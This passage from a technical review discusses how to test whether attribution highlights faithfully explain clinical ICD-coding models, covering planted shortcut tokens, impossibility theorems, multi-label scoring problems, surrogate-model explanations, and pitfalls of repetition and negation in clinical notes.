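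Zhao and Aletras used clipped and rescaled versions of the two leading tests, which scored below 40% by the same measure. Two of their four datasets and most of their attribution methods differed from those of Chan and colleagues, so the test versions may not explain the whole gap. Still, a diagnosticity of 77% for one version of comprehensiveness doesn't guarantee a similar score for another. Diagnosticity also depends on the attribution method. Of five methods, DeepLift gave the highest diagnosticity for soft comprehensiveness, 56.1%, but the second lowest for the ordinary version, 37.2%.

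Beating random scores is also an easy standard. A test that only counted the drug names and diagnoses among the top words would often rate a real explanation above a random one without running the model, because attribution methods tend to select such words and a random ranking of a long note mostly selects filler. Low diagnosticity is therefore a good reason to distrust a test, but a high value is only modest evidence that the test measures faithfulness.

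*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) keeps the idea of diagnosticity but replaces the random explanations. Its researchers edit a model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful. They apply this to written explanations, such as a sentence giving the model's reason for answering "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher. The same method would suit highlights, because researchers who change what a model relies on would know which highlights are faithful.

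### Planting a known answer

Training a model on altered data can also provide the known answer. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) enlarged three English datasets by 20% each with copied texts, to which they added artificial tokens that determined the label. Two of the datasets contained film reviews, and the third contained Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

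In the simplest shortcut, one token indicated label 0 and another indicated label 1. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if a context token was also present. In another, two tokens always appeared together and their order determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text with an odd token as a special case.

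Two checks showed that the models used the shortcut. BERT models and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of a fully artificial test set correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on the original texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

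Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of an attribution ranking (the top two places for a two-token shortcut). The table shows results on IMDB, the dataset of longer film reviews, with the better settings for integrated gradients and LIME.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
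|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

All four methods found the single token in the LSTM every time, but that success poorly predicted their performance on harder shortcuts. Input times gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut required a second token. The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts.

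Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length cut BERT's precision on the single token from 0.99 to about 0.4. (The input times gradient in this experiment adds up the products, whereas the InputXGrad of Edin and colleagues takes a length, so the poor results in the table may not carry over to theirs.)

This experiment evaluates attribution methods, but planted answers can also expose a faulty test. Zhou and Shah did something close to this with RoBERTa and film reviews. They randomised the labels and inserted a sentence that revealed the new label, such as "This is a great movie!" On an ordinary film-review model, the plain gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.327 and LIME 0.682. On the models with planted sentences, however, the gradient ranked 70% of the planted words at the top, LIME 72%, and the search that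 optimises comprehensiveness and sufficiency 67%.

The search did much better when only one of the two classes had a planted sentence, finding 92% of the words, compared with 84% for LIME and 77% for the gradient. In that case, removing the sentence produces a typical text of the opposite class, so the removal test makes the right comparison. When both classes have planted sentences, removal leaves a text typical of neither class. The comprehensiveness scores come from a different model, so comparing them with these results is only suggestive, but a large gap in comprehensiveness may not mean an equally large gap in faithfulness.

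Unlike comprehensiveness, a planted answer is hard to optimise directly, because the attribution method has no access to it.

### A planted word in a coding model

A version for ICD coding could use PLM-ICD and the code for type 2 diabetes. The tester invents two words, say "zorvane" and "quillomer", and adds them to the model's vocabulary so that the tokenizer doesn't split them. The words need letters because the preprocessing that Mullenbach and colleagues used would delete a token such as "#1".

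Next, the tester adds copies of randomly chosen training notes, enlarging the training set by a fifth. In half of the copies, the tester inserts "zorvane" at a random position and assigns the diabetes code, whether or not the original note had it. In the other half, the tester inserts "quillomer" and removes the diabetes code if it is present. All other codes stay the same. The tester then trains one model on the enlarged set and another on the original notes.

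On new notes altered in the same way, the model trained on the invented words should get the diabetes code right almost every time, and the ordinary model about half the time. On unaltered notes, the two should perform equally well for diabetes and every other code. If either check fails, the tester doesn't have a known answer and has to start again.

The tester can then see how often each attribution method ranks "zorvane" first for the diabetes code. The result is clearest for notes with no other sign of diabetes, because in other notes the model may also use words such as "metformin".

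The tester evaluates the faithfulness tests by calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the same explanations. If a method that misses "zorvane" gets a better comprehensiveness score than one that finds it, comprehensiveness has failed on a case with a known answer. A harder version would need two invented words, placed once in the same segment of the note and once in different segments. PLM-ICD can combine words from different segments only in its attention layer.

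Even a perfect result would leave a lot untested. Evidence in real notes is much less clean than an invented word that always decides the code. A diagnosis may appear five times, in three spellings, or after "no history of". The experiment can't test rare codes, because planting enough examples for the model to learn the shortcut would make the code common. It shows which word should rank first but not the correct order of the rest. It also uses a model trained for the purpose, and the hospital's own model may behave differently.

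Zhou and Shah also note that highlights can't show that a model made a prediction because something was missing from the text, and planting words doesn't remove this limit.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove limits on what anyone can learn about a model from attribution scores alone. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline, such as a blank input. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get by itself. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which many people consider an advantage.

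Suppose someone uses these scores to decide whether the output reacts to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the output does react, and specificity is the chance when it doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so it reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result across all the models a reasonably flexible neural network can represent.

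For example, if a model's only input is a blood glucose reading, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.5 at the patient's value, completeness requires a score of 0.3. The score is the same whether the output at the patient's value is still rising, has levelled off, or is falling after a peak of 0.9. It therefore doesn't show whether a slightly higher reading would raise the probability.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods do better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

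The theorem rules out less for clinical highlights than its title suggests, because it concerns small changes to inputs that can take many values, whereas a coder usually asks what would happen if a word were absent. It doesn't show that integrated gradients highlight the wrong words in a discharge summary, and the method did find nearly every single planted token in the long film reviews. But the theorem does undermine the argument that an attribution method must be faithful because its scores add up correctly.

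Bilodeau and colleagues also find that the gradient reliably shows how a model reacts to a sufficiently small change, and that all the methods they tested work on linear models. For other questions, one can query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model with limited steepness reacts to a 5% change in ten features. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could examine a whole note this way.

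A narrow question takes much less work to answer. To find out whether the diabetes code depends on "Larkfield", an engineer can mask the name in every note that contains it and record how the code's probability changes. The engineer doesn't need an attribution method for this test, but may need one to suspect "Larkfield" in the first place.

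## What changes when one note carries many labels?

An engineer who masks "Larkfield" and records only the diabetes code is measuring one output among thousands. Most faithfulness tests come from tasks with one answer per text, such as whether a film review is positive. Shanklin and colleagues define the tests for that setting, tracking the score of the class the model predicts for the original input as the input changes. A coding model has no single predicted class. *Beyond ICD Codes* reports that MIMIC-IV has 16,155 different ICD-10 diagnosis codes. For each note, a classifier that covers them all computes a probability for every code and assigns about sixteen.

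A tester can still calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for each code, but the results are harder to interpret than for a film review, partly because of the model's last layer.

### Probability that disappears

A single-label classifier usually ends in a softmax instead of the separate sigmoids of a coding model. Writing $z$ for the logits, the softmax probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

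Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so in a two-class classifier any probability that "positive" loses goes to "negative". If damage to the text lowers both logits by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, because the shift cancels out of the fraction. A multi-label classifier applies a sigmoid to each code's logit separately, so the same damage lowers the probability of every code.

Suppose a classifier assigns a note three codes: diabetes with probability 0.90, kidney disease with 0.85 and hip fracture with 0.95. A tester masks the words highlighted for diabetes, which are section headings. Masking them disturbs the encoder and lowers every logit by 1.79, so the probabilities drop to 0.60, 0.49 and 0.76. The diabetes highlight gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.30, although the masked words were not specific to diabetes.

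This argument rests on the formulas, not on measurements of a coding model. Real damage is unlikely to lower all the logits equally, so softmax offers only partial protection, and sigmoid models may be affected less than the example suggests. But the codes share one encoder, so a disturbance there can affect all of them. Most codes are also absent from most notes, so training should favor a low probability for any code the text doesn't support. The model would then tend to predict fewer codes for a badly damaged note, whichever words the tester removed.

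Sigmoids can also hide a real effect. If masking a highlight lowers a code from 0.999 to 0.99, the comprehensiveness is 0.009, which looks like nothing. In log-odds the fall is

$$\ln\frac{0.999}{0.001} - \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = 6.91 - 4.60 = 2.31$$

If a code's probability starts at 0.999, a fall of 2.31 in its logit lowers that probability by only 0.009. The same fall would take a code from 0.90 to 0.47 and, with a threshold of 0.5, remove it. The first code is saturated, meaning it has so much support that losing some of it barely changes its probability. Dividing the change by the original probability, as Edin and colleagues do, doesn't help, since 0.009 is still only 0.9% of 0.999.

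The sixteen codes in a note start from different probabilities, so differences in their raw falls in probability partly reflect how confident the model was in each code. Log-odds remove that effect but give too much weight to changes at very low probabilities, where a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as 2.31 but makes no practical difference. It seems sensible to report both measures, along with whether the code crossed the threshold.

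### Codes the model left out

Nearly all the codes have probabilities close to zero. If a rare code has a probability of 0.004, no highlight can have a comprehensiveness above 0.004. By contrast, when the tester keeps only the highlighted words, the probability will probably stay near zero, so the highlight gets a near-perfect sufficiency score, as would an empty one.

A coder may well want to know why the system left out a code. The useful words are then those that count against the code, and removing them should raise its probability. The version of comprehensiveness that clips negative values would score this rise as zero, so the tester has to decide in advance that a rise counts in the explanation's favour. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point about models that predict a number instead of a class, where someone has to specify which changes in the output support an explanation.

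Often no words in a note explain why a label was not assigned. A note about a hip fracture gets no malaria code because nothing in it concerns malaria, and highlighting words can't show that absence.

### What happens to the other codes

The headings example suggests a simple check, which is to look at the other codes. Let $r_\ell$ be the rationale for code $\ell$. For any other code $m$, the off-target change is

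$$\Delta_{m \mid \ell} = p_m(x) - p_m(x \setminus r_\ell)$$

If $m$ and $\ell$ are the same code, this is comprehensiveness.

Suppose that in the three-code note the highlight for diabetes is "diabetic nephropathy", which means kidney disease caused by diabetes. Masking it has these effects:

| Code | Full note | Phrase masked | Fall | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
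| Kidney disease | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 3.12 |
| Hip fracture | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Removing the phrase lowers the diabetes score by the same amount as masking the headings did, so comprehensiveness for diabetes is again 0.30. The fracture score barely changes, though it fell from 0.95 to 0.76 when the tester masked the headings. This suggests that the phrase carries information about particular codes and that removing it doesn't disrupt the model in general.

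The kidney code's score falls more than twice as far as the diabetes code's, even though the phrase was the highlight for diabetes. This should not count against the explanation, because the phrase is evidence for both codes. The note presumably has other evidence for diabetes, such as a drug or a blood test, but less for kidney disease. A rule that rewarded highlights for affecting only their own code would penalize an accurate highlight here.

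Large off-target changes are more worrying when they affect codes with no medical or statistical connection to the highlighted words. The choice of comparison codes therefore matters, and a tester should make it before seeing the results.

Removing the rationales for other codes is a stricter baseline than removing random words. An attribution method could pick out the words that matter most to the model overall and return nearly the same ranking for every code. It would still easily beat random removal, because most of a long note is filler. But if the diabetes score falls by 0.30 when its own rationale is removed, and by an average of 0.28 when other codes' rationales of the same length are removed, the rationale is barely specific to diabetes. The average should exclude related codes, because "diabetic nephropathy" may be the top evidence for kidney disease too.

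### Codes that travel together

Sometimes a word affects the prediction of a code it doesn't medically support. The model can learn from any pattern that helps predict a code, so it can use evidence for one code to predict another.

Suppose 45% of a hospital's training notes have a code for hypertension, but 90% of those that mention dialysis do, because kidney failure and high blood pressure often occur together. The model can reduce its training error by letting "dialysis" raise the probability of hypertension. The same word feeds into the calculations for both codes, so the model doesn't need to pass the kidney code to the hypertension code. The classifiers with label-wise attention described earlier have no such connection at the output.

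A new patient is on dialysis after an injury to both kidneys and has normal blood pressure. The model gives hypertension a probability of 0.80, and masking "dialysis" lowers it to 0.45. As in the Larkfield Clinic example, a faithful method should highlight "dialysis" for the hypertension code, even though a coder would rightly reject the word as evidence of that diagnosis.

Engineers can use off-target changes to find links between labels, but not to judge whether those links are harmful. Co-occurrence is real information, and it may help the model with a diagnosis that the doctor mentioned only indirectly. Some researchers deliberately build relations between codes into their models to improve predictions for rare codes. If removing the rationale for kidney disease regularly lowers the model's score for hypertension across hundreds of notes, someone can read those notes and check whether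 they document high blood pressure.

### One number for thousands of codes

After testing many notes, the researcher has to combine the results, and here the rarity of most codes matters a great deal. Suppose a test covers 100 cases, where a case is one code assigned to one note. Ninety of them concern the same common code and have a comprehensiveness of 0.60. The other ten concern ten rare codes, with one case each, and have a comprehensiveness of 0.10. Averaging over cases gives

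$$\frac{90 \times 0.60 + 10 \times 0.10}{100} = 0.55$$

while averaging within each code first, and then over the eleven codes, gives

$$\frac{0.60 + 10 \times 0.10}{11} = 0.15$$

Both averages are correct. A coder who opens a random highlight can expect about 0.55, while 0.15 describes the typical code. Research on coding accuracy uses the same two averages, called micro and macro. *Beyond ICD Codes* uses micro F1 as its main measure and adds macro F1 to show performance across individual codes. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds.

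Averaging over codes requires deciding how to treat codes with no cases. If eleven more codes never came up in the test and the researcher entered them as zeros, the average would drop from 0.15 to 0.07. Calculation details like this have had large effects on accuracy figures. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), the benchmark in which PLM-ICD performed best, reports that earlier work calculated macro F1 poorly and that correcting the calculation doubled the score.

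An average across labels can hide poor results on rare ones. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, provides an example, though it concerns yeast genes and not clinical notes. White built a simple linear imitation of several classifiers and checked how often its predictions matched theirs. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, about 82% of the labels assigned by the imitation were also assigned by the forest. For three rare labels, the figure was between 11% and 27%. Common labels dominated the overall figure because it pooled the predictions for all labels.

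White also left out labels with fewer than five positive predictions in the test data, and in one dataset dropped 11 of the 27 labels because they had fewer than ten positive examples. This is understandable, since one or two examples provide very little evidence. But most codes in MIMIC-III are just as rare, so the same rule would remove them from a medical coding study. Reporting results separately by code frequency, for example for codes with fewer than 10, 10 to 100, and more than 100 training notes, would at least show where there is too little evidence. A rare code's score is still weak evidence if it comes from a single case, whichever average includes it.

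### Which codes count

The researcher also has to choose which codes to test in each note. Suppose human coders assigned sixteen codes to a stay and the model assigned fourteen, ten of which match. The researcher could test the fourteen predicted codes, the ten correct ones or the sixteen "gold" codes from the hospital's record.

The fourteen predicted codes appear on a coder's screen, and they include the four apparent mistakes. Those four may be the most important to test, because a faithful highlight could reveal why the model went wrong. Testing only the correct codes leaves them out, and could make a method look better than it is if the method works well only when the model relies on ordinary medical evidence. Testing all sixteen gold codes adds six that the model missed. Their probabilities are already low and can't fall much further when the highlighted words are removed, which limits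 their comprehensiveness scores.

Gold codes may also be incomplete. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) found signs that the hospital's records omit some frequently used codes, with undercoding of up to 35% for some of them. Some of the four apparent mistakes may therefore be correct. This hardly affects faithfulness tests that use predicted codes, because the aim is to explain what the model did.

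The set of predicted codes depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds codes that start from lower probabilities and can't fall as far, which would lower the average comprehensiveness even if the highlights stayed the same. A researcher comparing two models also needs to use codes that both models assigned, or differences in the codes will mix with differences in the explanations. With one model or two, the list of codes should come from the full note and stay fixed. If the researcher redrew it after each removal of text, codes that had fallen below the threshold would drop out of the results.

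### Testing the whole note at once

Some researchers remove the highlighted words for all codes together and measure how well the model codes the remaining text. Li and colleagues, for example, measure the precision of the model's top five or eight codes. This takes much less computation than testing each code separately, and it shows whether the highlighted text as a whole contains what the model needs.

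A whole-note score, computed by removing the highlighted words for all codes together, can't show whether each highlight belongs to the right code. Suppose a faulty program swaps two highlights, so that "metformin" appears under hip fracture and "fall from ladder" under diabetes. The same words are removed, so the whole-note score doesn't change, but separate scores for the two codes would probably drop sharply.

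The amount of text removed also grows quickly with the number of codes. Removing ten words for each of sixteen codes takes out 160 words if none overlap, or about 11% of an average MIMIC-III note. At a hundred words per code, the total would be 1,600, which is longer than the entire average note. A test that removes at most 5% of a 2,000-token note for one code can therefore remove most of the note when it covers all sixteen.

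Precision also measures something different from probability. If removing the highlighted words halves every probability but leaves the top five codes unchanged, precision at five stays the same. It can even rise if the removed words had led the model to an incorrect code. A whole-note score is best read as a measure of how much coding performance depends on the highlighted text.

### The number of model runs

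Testing each code separately takes a lot of computation, about 3,200 model runs for an average note and one attribution method. The standard MIMIC-III test set that Edin and colleagues describe has 3,372 discharge summaries, so testing all of them takes about 10.8 million runs per method. At an assumed speed of fifty runs a second, that is about 60 hours for one method and 25 days for ten, not including the time to calculate the attributions.

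Some of the additional measurements need no extra runs. Every run gives the probabilities of all the codes, so a program that saves them already has the off-target changes. For sixteen codes there are $16 \times 15 = 240$ of these changes at each step of the comprehensiveness test. The codes can also share a random baseline, because a random order doesn't depend on the code. One series of 100 removals and 100 additions covers all sixteen codes with 200 runs instead of 3,200. A single order could be unrepresentative for every code at once, so it is worth using some of the saved runs to test several orders.

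Using five cut-offs instead of 100 steps reduces the number of runs to 160 per note and method, but gives a coarser score. Another option is to test a sample of the codes, but a simple random sample of cases will consist mostly of common codes. A researcher who wants to learn about rare codes has to sample them deliberately and weight the results afterwards.

### Explaining several labels together

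A separate literature covers how to explain multi-label predictions jointly. *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest* (2022) offers strategies for explaining one label or the whole set of predicted labels. Most of this work uses simple models and tabular data instead of long texts, but some of the same problems arise.

*Explaining Multi-Label Black-Box Classifiers for Health Applications*, by Panigutti, Guidotti and colleagues, presents MARLENA, a method that produces one rule to explain all the labels a classifier gives an example. MARLENA finds real examples with similar features and similar predicted labels, generates 1,000 artificial ones like them, and runs the classifier on the artificial examples. It then trains a decision tree on the results and takes the rule from the branch that applies to the original example.

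One of the three test datasets consisted of 978 short clinical texts with 45 possible ICD-9 codes, and each feature recorded whether a word was present. For one text about kidney problems, the rule required "hydronephrosis", "pyelectasis", "normal" and "mild" to be present and "reflux" and "duplication" to be absent. It predicted the codes for both hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with urine) and urinary incontinence. Unlike a highlight, the rule can use the absence of a word. But it doesn't show which conditions belong to which code, so a coder who doubts the incontinence code has no particular word to check.

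Panigutti and colleagues scored the rules against the classifier's predictions rather than the correct codes, which suits a test of explanations. Their "hit" score is the share of labels on which the decision tree and the classifier agree for a given example. On the clinical texts it was 0.99 or 1.00 in every comparison, but a tree that never assigned any code would score almost as high. Each text has 1.25 codes on average, so if the classifier assigns about that many of the 45 possible codes, such a tree would score $1 - 1.25/45 = 0.97$. If the classifier assigned sixteen of 16,155 codes, the same tree would score 0.999.

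They also reported F1 between the tree and the classifier on similar real texts. F1 is more informative here because it ignores the codes that both leave out. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across three classifiers and two versions of the method. Rules averaged between about one and five conditions, compared with eight to twelve for a single decision tree trained on all the test texts. The averages exclude a few texts for which the method returned no rule for the random forest.

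*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) extends the approach to a patient's history. It explains a recurrent network that reads codes from past hospital visits, not clinical text, and predicts diagnoses for the next visit, grouped into 272 categories. The network ends in a softmax even though several diagnoses can be correct, so the researchers explained its ten highest-ranked predictions. Off-target changes would need different treatment in this model, because lowering the probability of one diagnosis raises the combined probability of the others.

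Doctor XAI masks related codes together. If a patient's history contains 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4, which are all disorders of fluid or acid balance, masking only one leaves the model with nearly the same information, so Doctor XAI masks every code that shares the prefix 276. In the paper's example, sorting a history's seven different codes into three groups reduces the number of possible maskings from $2^7 = 128$ to $2^3 = 8$.

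Starting from ten real neighbours, the trees built with grouped masking matched the network's predictions with an average F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.73 when the program varied each feature independently. With fifty neighbours, the gap narrowed to 0.79 versus 0.76. The test examples were held-out artificial patients generated by the same process as the training examples, so part of the difference may arise because grouped masking produces patients for whom the network's predictions are easier to imitate. The scores are also micro-averaged, so they don't show how well the trees did on rare diagnoses.

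### Same predictions, different features

MARLENA and Doctor XAI evaluate an explanation by how well a simple model imitates the original model. White's method, FLEX, does the same on a larger scale, but the FLEX study gives a reason to doubt this kind of evidence.

FLEX sees only a classifier's inputs and its yes-or-no predictions. For each label $\ell$ it calculates a weight for every feature:

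$$w_\ell = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} (\mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-})$$

Here $\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the average input among examples that received the label, $\mu_\ell^{-}$ is the average among the rest, and $S$ describes how the features vary together among examples with the same label. The term $\gamma I$ keeps the calculation stable. A feature with a positive weight counts towards the label, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The weights describe the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, so they aren't highlights for a particular note.

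Calculating $S$ separately for each label would be unreliable when few examples have that label, so FLEX pools all the labels. White tested this on five standard datasets of yeast genes, proteins, music, images and emails, with between 6 and 53 labels. Pooling helped most on the emails, which had 1,001 features and an average of 64 positive examples per label. It raised the AUC there from 0.814 to 0.994. (AUC is the chance that an example with the label gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.) On the protein data, pooling lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.999 to 0.980.

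The AUC was at least 0.90 in all 30 combinations of five datasets and six classifiers, and above 0.96 in 25 of them. However, White fitted FLEX to the same test examples and predictions used to score it. With 1,001 weights and a few dozen positive examples, a formula can match the data it was fitted to much better than new data. In one of White's comparisons, the decision trees and sparse linear models learned from a separate training set, which gives FLEX an advantage unrelated to its explanations. White discloses this difference.

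Classifiers whose predictions mostly agreed often relied on different features. On average, the share of predictions on which two classifiers disagreed ranged from 0.4% for proteins to 10.7% for music. For one email label, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their twenty most important words in any of ten repetitions. For another label, the same word was the most important in every classifier that White checked.

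A simple model built to imitate a classifier can make similar predictions from different words, just as two classifiers can. A high AUC for FLEX or a high F1 for MARLENA therefore doesn't show that the explanation lists the features the original model used. Removing the listed features and rerunning the original model is a more direct test, although removal tests have their own faults.

White may overstate how similar the predictions were. When most examples lack most labels, classifiers can agree almost all the time by leaving out the same labels, a problem that also affects MARLENA's hit score. For the music label "happy-pleased", one of White's main examples of unstable explanations, one classifier assigned the label to 26 pieces and another to 58. Some of the difference in features could also come from comparing regression coefficients with random forest importance scores, which measure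 different things.

White proposes using the concentration of a label's FLEX weights, measured as the largest weight divided by the average, as a warning sign. The classifiers tended to agree more on the important features when concentration was high. The rank correlation between concentration and disagreement was −0.57 for emails and −0.55 for proteins. It was also negative on the other three datasets, but too weak to distinguish from chance.

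A warning that appears when the weights are spread over many words could help find ICD codes whose explanations are likely to change when a hospital retrains its model. It is a poor guide to whether the model's reasons are good, because many weak signs can add up to a sound diagnosis. It can also miss a bad reason when a single word dominates. In the Larkfield model, for example, one word controls the diabetes code, so the weights would probably be highly concentrated and the warning would never appear.

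## What makes clinical notes hard to test on?

A discharge summary may name the same diagnosis in the patient's history, the account of the hospital stay and the list of final diagnoses, so masking one mention may not change the model's prediction. Clinicians also record conditions the patient doesn't have, abbreviate heavily, and write thousands of words around the few phrases that matter for a code. All of this can make an accurate highlight score poorly or an inaccurate one score well.

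### Three mentions of one diagnosis

Suppose a note names hypertension three times and the model needs only one mention to assign the code. An attribution method correctly ranks the three mentions first. Masking the first two doesn't change the code's probability, but masking the third as well lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05. The drops are 0, 0 and 0.9, which average 0.3.

In a second note, hypertension appears once and the method again ranks it first. The probability drops by 0.9 at the first step and then stays the same, so the average drop over three steps is 0.9. Both rankings are perfect, and the scores differ only because one doctor wrote the word more often.

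The first note is a larger version of the OR model, and normalisation would correct its score, since 0.3 is the highest value possible over three steps. Testing more steps also narrows the gap between the two notes. Over 100 steps, a perfect ranking scores 0.88 on the first note and 0.90 on the second. But more steps help only if every mention ranks near the top. If the method ranks the third mention 60th, only the last 41 steps include the fall, and the score is 0.37.

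Removing one word at a time gives each mention a score of zero, the same as a filler word. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all orders of removal, give each mention 0.3, because each is the last one removed in a third of the orders.

A tester can instead mask all the mentions together, but has to find them first. "HTN" and "high blood pressure" mean the same as "hypertension", and a drug such as lisinopril suggests it. Other mentions look alike but differ in meaning, such as "pneumonia in 2015" and "admitted with pneumonia". The number of mentions may also affect the model's prediction. Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) that repetition can signal importance or confirm an earlier finding.

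### How much of a record is repeated

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a US hospital group, written from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, though part of the rise may be an artefact, because the first notes in the collection had little earlier text to match. The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

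Searle and colleagues used MIMIC-III and the records of stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London to compare each note with the previous note of the same type from the same hospital stay. The average overlap ranged from about 43% to 65%.

Copied text seems to be less common in discharge summaries. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, removed copied and templated text from the records of 1,000 Stanford patients. This cut 47.3% of all the text, but only 22% of the text in discharge summaries was copied. In MIMIC-III they removed 12%, but they could only look for repeated sentences and paragraphs because that database doesn't record where text came from.

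These figures mostly describe copying between notes, which matters for a model that reads the whole record. For a classifier that reads one discharge summary, only repetition within that summary matters, and none of the three studies counted how often a single summary names each diagnosis. Such repetition clearly happens, since Edin and colleagues warn that when a note mentions hypertension several times, the experts who marked the evidence may have marked only the first mention.

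Templates can repeat evidence in different words. If a hospital's software adds "weigh yourself every morning" only to the discharge instructions of patients with heart failure, a model could learn to assign the heart failure code from that sentence alone. Masking every "heart failure" and "CHF" would then leave the predicted probability high, and an explanation that highlighted the weighing advice would be faithful to the model, even if it looked odd to a coder.

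### Findings that count only together

The ICD-10 code for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure requires both hypertension and heart failure. Suppose a model gives this code a probability of 0.90 when the note contains both terms, and 0.05 when either or both are missing. Masking "hypertension" alone lowers the probability by 0.85, and so does masking "heart failure" alone. If each term is scored by the drop from masking it alone, the two scores add up to 1.70, even though masking both terms lowers the probability by only 0.85.

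A tester can distinguish joint evidence from repeated evidence with four runs of the model. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability with both phrases in the note, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the probabilities with only one of them, and $p_0$ the probability with neither. The interaction is

$$p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0$$

For the two findings, this is $0.90 - 0.05 - 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85$. For two interchangeable mentions of one diagnosis, it is $0.90 - 0.90 - 0.90 + 0.05 = -0.85$. A value of zero means the phrases contribute independently on the probability scale. Testing every pair among 20 candidate phrases takes 211 runs (one for the full note, 20 with one phrase masked and 190 with two). This is feasible for a single code, but testing pairs wouldn't reveal evidence that needs three phrases at once.

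Real notes can combine both patterns. If a note mentions hypertension three times and heart failure once, masking "heart failure" lowers the probability by 0.85, while masking any one "hypertension" doesn't change it. Single-word removal therefore gives all the credit to heart failure, although the model needs both findings. If the doctor then pastes in a second sentence about heart failure, neither finding gets any credit, even though the model's rule is the same.

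### Denied and doubtful diagnoses

Deleting a word from a clinical note can add evidence for a code, whereas perturbation tests are based on the assumption that deletion removes evidence. Suppose a model reads "denies chest pain" and gives the chest-pain code a probability of 0.03, and deleting "denies" raises that probability to 0.70. The comprehensiveness of "denies" is then 0.03 − 0.70 = −0.67, and clipping this score to zero would hide the word's influence.

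The tester could instead mask the whole statement. The probability would probably stay near 0.03, because a note that never mentions chest pain shouldn't get the code either. Both results are valid. Deleting "denies" shows that the model uses the negation, and masking the statement shows that a denied symptom and an unmentioned one have the same effect on the code's probability. If the model had given the code 0.70 with "denies" in the note, and deleting the word made no difference, the model would be ignoring negation.

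One negation often covers several findings. Deleting "denies" from "denies chest pain, palpitations or fever" could raise the probabilities of three codes. If the word was highlighted for one code, the increases for the others would appear as off-target changes.

Sufficiency has a related problem because it keeps the top-ranked words and masks the words around them. Suppose a note contains "treated for pneumonia" and later "repeat X-ray shows no pneumonia", and the model gives the pneumonia code a probability of 0.80. If the highlight includes both instances of "pneumonia" but not "no", both mentions appear positive. The probability might rise to 0.95, for a sufficiency of −0.15, so the highlight looks better than sufficient because the test masked the evidence against the code.

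Other qualifiers change which code is correct. Removing "family" from "family history of breast cancer" turns a relative's disease into the patient's own past disease, which has a different code. Expressions of doubt affect the code less predictably. Under US rules, hospital coders must treat a diagnosis still described as "probable" at discharge as if the doctor had confirmed it. If a model has learned this convention, removing "probable" should barely change its output, so a small change doesn't show that the model ignores uncertainty.

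### Tokens, words, phrases and sentences

The size of the removed unit affects what text remains. For example, the sentence "Nonischemic cardiomyopathy, EF 25%" describes a disease of the heart muscle that isn't caused by blocked arteries. The ejection fraction (EF) is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and 25% is low.

| Unit removed | What remains | Problem for the test |
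|---|---|---|
| Token "non" | "ischemic cardiomyopathy, EF 25%" | The note now states a different diagnosis |
| Word "nonischemic" | "cardiomyopathy, EF 25%" | The diagnosis is less specific |
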